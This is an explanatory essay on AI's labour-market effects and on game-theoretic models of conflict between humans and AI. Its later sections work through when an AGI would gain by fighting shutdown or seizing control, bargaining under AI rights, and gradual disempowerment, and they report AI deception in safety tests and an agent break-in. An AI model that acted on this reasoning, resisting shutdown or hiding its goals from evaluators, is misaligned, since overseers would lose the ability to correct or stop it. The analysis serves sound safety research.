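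The evidence so far is about jobs, and most of it shows a change for particular groups. Fortune (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab finds a stable labour market, but that Stanford researchers found a 16% relative decline in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford researchers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, published an update in August 2026, with a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement", which puts these workers 19% below their peers.

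The venture capital firm a16z points out that the researchers also found more entry-level jobs where AI assists workers instead of replacing them. Casilli argues in *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* that economists are looking for young workers in the wrong places. The researchers used a large payroll database, which leaves out people who work for themselves. Some of the decline could therefore be young workers moving to less secure work, which would still reduce what they can spend.

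Layoff announcements are weaker evidence. Block cut 40% of its workforce, Snap 16% and Amazon 30,000 jobs, but Gies College of Business' *The Economics of AI Anxiety* (2026) attributes much of this to overhiring during the pandemic. An executive told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI had given "air cover" to cuts that were coming anyway. Firms have an obvious reason to cite AI, since investors prefer hearing about new technology to hearing about past mistakes.

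Even if AI did cause the decline among the young, firms may have replaced too many workers for a reason other than lost demand. *The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang, 2026) explains this through training. Juniors used to learn judgement by doing routine work that the firm needed anyway, so training them cost nothing extra. Once a machine does that work more cheaply, a firm that hires a junior is paying for training. Suppose training costs 60 and produces a senior worth 100 to whichever firm employs them. If half of all trained seniors leave for a rival, training is worth only 50 on average to the firm that pays for it. The firm therefore hires no juniors, although the industry would gain 40 from each one, and short-sighted managers make the problem worse.

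This is also an externality, but it works through the labour market rather than through customers. It also explains why young workers are hit first, which the layoff model cannot explain because all its workers are alike. The remedy differs too, as Zhang wants universities to run short residencies that are useful to firms while students develop judgement.

Workers can also adapt. In the model in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026), young people choose different first jobs when automation changes what those jobs lead to, which softens the effect on relative wages. But automation in one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder, so senior jobs are not necessarily safe just because machines took the junior ones first.

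Economists disagree about how far this will go. Fortune (2026) reports that Tyler Cowen told a conference AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs. He also worries about how hard it will be to adjust. Anton Korinek thinks artificial general intelligence, if developers achieve it, would not resemble another Industrial Revolution. We can't tell from present figures who is right, because both expect the largest changes to come later.

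Nearly all this evidence concerns work that software can do, and there is much less evidence about physical work. Tesla's production target for Optimus does not show how many of the robots do a job that a person used to do.

### Hanson's case for slow and steady displacement

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect gradual displacement no matter how eager firms are to automate. In an abridged essay published by MIT Technology Review, he observes that computers have improved exponentially, by many powers of ten, while displacing people from jobs at a modest and fairly constant rate. He attributes this to enormous differences in the computing power that jobs require. If so, the rate may stay modest even if computers improve by many more powers of ten.

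Suppose the computing power needed to do different jobs ranges over 20 powers of ten, with 5% of jobs in each. If the available computing power grows tenfold every five years, machines become able to do another 1% of jobs each year. Displacement is then steady and takes a century, even though computing power grows exponentially. Hanson estimates that ordinary robots will need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs, an average of 0.25% to 0.5% of jobs a year.

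The argument assumes that jobs are spread evenly across many powers of ten in the computing power they require. If half of all jobs lay within the same two powers of ten, machines could take over that half in ten years. Past machines mostly did one kind of work each, whereas the same language model can write code, draft reports and analyse data. This suggests that many office jobs may need similar abilities and could come within reach at about the same time. The long record Hanson relies on is good evidence about specialised machines but weaker evidence about general ones. Better software also reduces the computing power a job requires, so displacement can speed up even if hardware does not.

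Hanson also describes how brain emulations, computer models copied from the brains of particular people, could break the steady pattern. He thinks they could be ready within roughly a century, well before ordinary robots can do nearly everything. An emulation could do the same job as the person it was copied from, so displacement would no longer have to go from easy jobs to hard ones.

The pace of displacement also affects how much firms over-automate in the layoff trap. If machines take 1% of jobs a year, displaced workers have more time to find other work before the next group joins them. If this lets them recover 80% of their old pay, the ten firms in the example would automate 59% of tasks when 50% would suit them best, a gap of 9 percentage points. If displacement came so fast that workers recovered nothing, the gap would be 45 points.

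## When the machine is itself a player

Most of the models so far assume that whoever builds the most advanced machine will command it. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, an unsafe AI may cause a disaster, but only by chance. If a machine can plan and has aims of its own, the machine and the people dealing with it each choose what to do based on what they expect the other to do. To have aims, a machine only has to choose its actions for the results they bring, which doesn't require feelings or consciousness.

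### Trust or pre-empt

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a game between an AGI and a single human authority. The humans can trust the machine and leave it running, or pre-empt it by shutting it down. The machine can cooperate, which includes accepting a shutdown, or fight for permanent control. Saklakov mostly ranks the outcomes without giving numbers, so the numbers below are illustrative and fit that ranking, with the humans' payoff first.

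| | Machine cooperates | Machine fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | 5, 5 | −4, 3 |
| Humans pre-empt | 2, 0 | −1, 3 |

Fighting is worth 10 to the machine if it succeeds, and it has a 30% chance of success, so fighting is worth 3 on average. Cooperating is worth 5, or nothing if the humans shut the machine down. If they do so with probability p, fighting pays when

$$0.3\times 10 > 5(1-p),$$

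which means that p has to be above 40%. The humans do better by pre-empting if they think the machine is more likely than not to fight.

This is a stag hunt, so fear of shutdown can cause a conflict that neither side wanted. If the machine's estimate of p rises from 10% to 50%, it does better by fighting, even though its aims have not changed. Humans who foresee this have more reason to shut it down first.

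If the machine's chance of success is above 50%, fighting is worth more than 5 to it, and it will fight even people who would never shut it down. The humans' best reply is to pre-empt, so conflict is the only equilibrium. Saklakov's main result is that peace can be an equilibrium only if the machine would be worse off attacking people who trust it.

### The value of avoiding shutdown

Saklakov derives a more general condition from a model with many time steps. The machine earns a reward r in each step while it is running, and values each later step at γ (gamma) times the one before. Under human control, it faces a chance p of permanent shutdown in every step. Fighting costs C once and always succeeds, after which nobody can shut the machine down. Fighting pays when

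$$\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}-C>\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The left side is the value of taking control, and the right side is the value of cooperating. If γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown, p, is 1%, taking control is worth 99 steps' reward before costs and cooperating is worth about 50. The machine therefore takes control if the cost is less than about 49 steps' reward. If p is only 0.1%, that limit drops to 8 steps' reward. For a less patient machine, with γ at 0.9 and p at 10%, the limit is 3.7 steps' reward.

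If p is zero, the machine never fights, because it earns the same reward whether or not humans are in charge. A weakness of the main result is that Saklakov keeps p fixed even when the humans choose to trust the machine. If trusting it meant never shutting it down, peace would always be an equilibrium in this model. But people would struggle to make that promise credible, since they would want to replace the machine when a better one became available. Keeping the promise would also prevent them from shutting down a faulty machine.

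Saklakov proposes designing machines that would be worse off if they fought people, for example by building in a very large penalty for harming or disobeying them. The "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), which Saklakov cites, suggests a less drastic design, in which a machine that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let them stop it. Suppose the machine aims to help people and thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without permission is worth 2 on average. If people know which case is true and stop the action when it would hurt them, leaving the decision to them is worth 6 on average.

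With either design, people still have to know that it worked. Saklakov points out that nobody may have enough computing power to calculate a complex system's best plan, and so to work out whether the system would gain by fighting. People who can't tell a safe machine from a dangerous one may shut down both.

### From conflict to trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. Each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining an AI. The payoffs take this form because each side wants the resources that the other uses, such as computing power, as well as safety from attack.

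Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would support the company if the old system resisted. Threatening the old system with punishment would do little to deter it from resisting, since it already expects to lose everything.

A right not to be shut down may not solve this, because the owners lose whatever the machine gains. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the humans would have to share the 5,000 they could gain by exploiting an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to revolt, and the humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If exploitation were worth only 3,999, no division would satisfy both. Even if a division did satisfy both, the humans would be tempted to take back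 what they had given.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could design a vaccine, for instance, in return for computing time to use as it liked. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 gained from an attack. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, in which both sides can prefer peace.

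Those 1,667 trades all count equally, however far off they are. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only for very patient players. If each trade is worth δ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a player that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would do better by attacking, however long trade could continue. Many trades a day would make peace easier to sustain.

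Each side also has to trust the other. If lasting trade is worth 5,001, a player should choose it only when 99.9% sure that the other will not attack. If trade is worth 10,000, the player needs to be only 17% sure. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than an attack, and a legal right helps partly by showing the machine what people intend.

### A partner that no longer needs the bargain

Trade can continue even if machines are better than people at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is short of computing power might pay people to maintain its hardware so that it could use that power for something more valuable. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it may gain more by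 taking their share than by hiring them.

A machine that becomes much stronger may also break a bargain that both sides once preferred to war. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is worth 40% of the original resources to each side, so both prefer an equal division. If the machine's chance of winning rises to 90%, war is worth 72% to the machine and 8% to the humans, and the machine would gain by breaking a bargain that gave it half. A new bargain could still prevent war, but it would leave humans with at most 28%.

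Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that humans could no longer enforce an equilibrium once AGI surpassed them. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes even stronger rights, including an inalienable right for an AI to own its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computing power it needs to exist. It argues that superintelligences would stay loyal partly because they would need protection from each other. This gives them a reason to keep a legal order among themselves, but that order could exclude humans.

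Rights could also help a machine reach that level of power, since it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Suppose conflict now is certain without rights, and humans would have a 50% chance of losing it. With rights, there is peace unless the machine becomes too strong to resist, in which case humans are sure to lose. Granting rights is then safer if the machine's chance of becoming too strong is below 50%. But if the chance of conflict without rights is only 40%, humans have a 20% chance of losing, and granting rights is safer only if the machine's chance of becoming too strong is below 20%. Salib and Goldstein assume that conflict is almost certain without rights, so they conclude that rights probably reduce the danger.

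Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and would have to report how they used their computing power. Salib and Goldstein also advise against giving AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves. They would rather grant the basic rights too early than too late, and they expect people to withdraw those rights if an AI did something frightening. But an AI has less reason to rely on rights that people can easily withdraw, and granting rights early is riskier if people can't easily withdraw them.

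### Losing influence without a fight

Peaceful trade could still leave people controlling very little. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if no machine ever tried to seize power. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because people supply work and judgement that these institutions need. If machines supply that work and judgement more cheaply, institutions can prosper without the people they used to depend on.

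Each handover can make sense by itself. A firm that lets a machine choose its suppliers may decide faster than a rival whose managers check every choice, so the rival has to follow or lose business. Suppose machine-run firms start with 10% of the market and grow by 20% a year, while firms run by people do not grow. The machine-run firms will have about 90% of the market after 24 years, even if none of the other firms hands decisions to machines. With growth of 1% a year, this would take about 440 years. The timing therefore depends on how much better machines are at making decisions, and on whether customers or laws favour firms that keep people in charge.

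This is a prisoner's dilemma between human institutions. Saklakov's remedy would not help, because the dilemma remains even when machines do exactly what their users ask. A board can in principle reclaim its decisions, but by then the machines may be making too many decisions too fast for anyone to judge. A board that acted alone would also fall behind its competitors.

A law could bind all the firms at once, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. Displacing workers would also weaken the public, because strikes would lose their force and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

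Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or public payments, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Giving machines property rights could hasten either outcome, because machines could then spend and invest for themselves.

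The role of human work has not declined in this way so far. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. They argue that this may not last, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks while AI could replace people across nearly all mental work. That depends on further progress, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress.

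### What existing systems reveal about machine goals

The confrontation models apply only to a machine with fairly stable goals that extend into the future. To show that such a machine would resist shutdown, Saklakov relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues. It states that in a broad class of simple environments, the best plan for almost any randomly chosen goal avoids shutdown. But developers do not choose goals at random, and a trained system need not follow the best plan for any single goal. Both models also treat humanity as one player with a single view on whether to shut a system down.

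Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that existing systems can reason strategically. In a safety test, GPT-4 pretended to be blind to get a person's help. When Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude to have unwanted goals, the model reasoned that it should hide them until it had passed its evaluations. These examples show that models can deceive people to reach a goal. They are much weaker evidence of which goals models acquire in ordinary training, because the testers set the task in the first case and trained the goals in the second.

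Other evidence suggests that current systems' goals are not very stable. The language models in Pham and colleagues' race played very differently when their instructions changed, which doesn't fit a player with one fixed reward. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* adds that even developers cannot see what an AI system is maximising, so nobody can yet determine the machine's payoffs from observation.

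Salib and Goldstein class today's systems as "low-power", meaning that people can reliably control them whatever goals the systems have. Most of their evidence about these systems' abilities dates from 2024 or earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes the claim of reliable control harder to defend. But OpenAI could still pause its training afterwards, and a break-in during a test does not show that the agents' goal was lasting control.

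Gradual disempowerment requires only that machines make decisions well enough for institutions to gain by using them. It does not depend on the machines' goals, so evidence that present systems have no lasting goals would not count against it.
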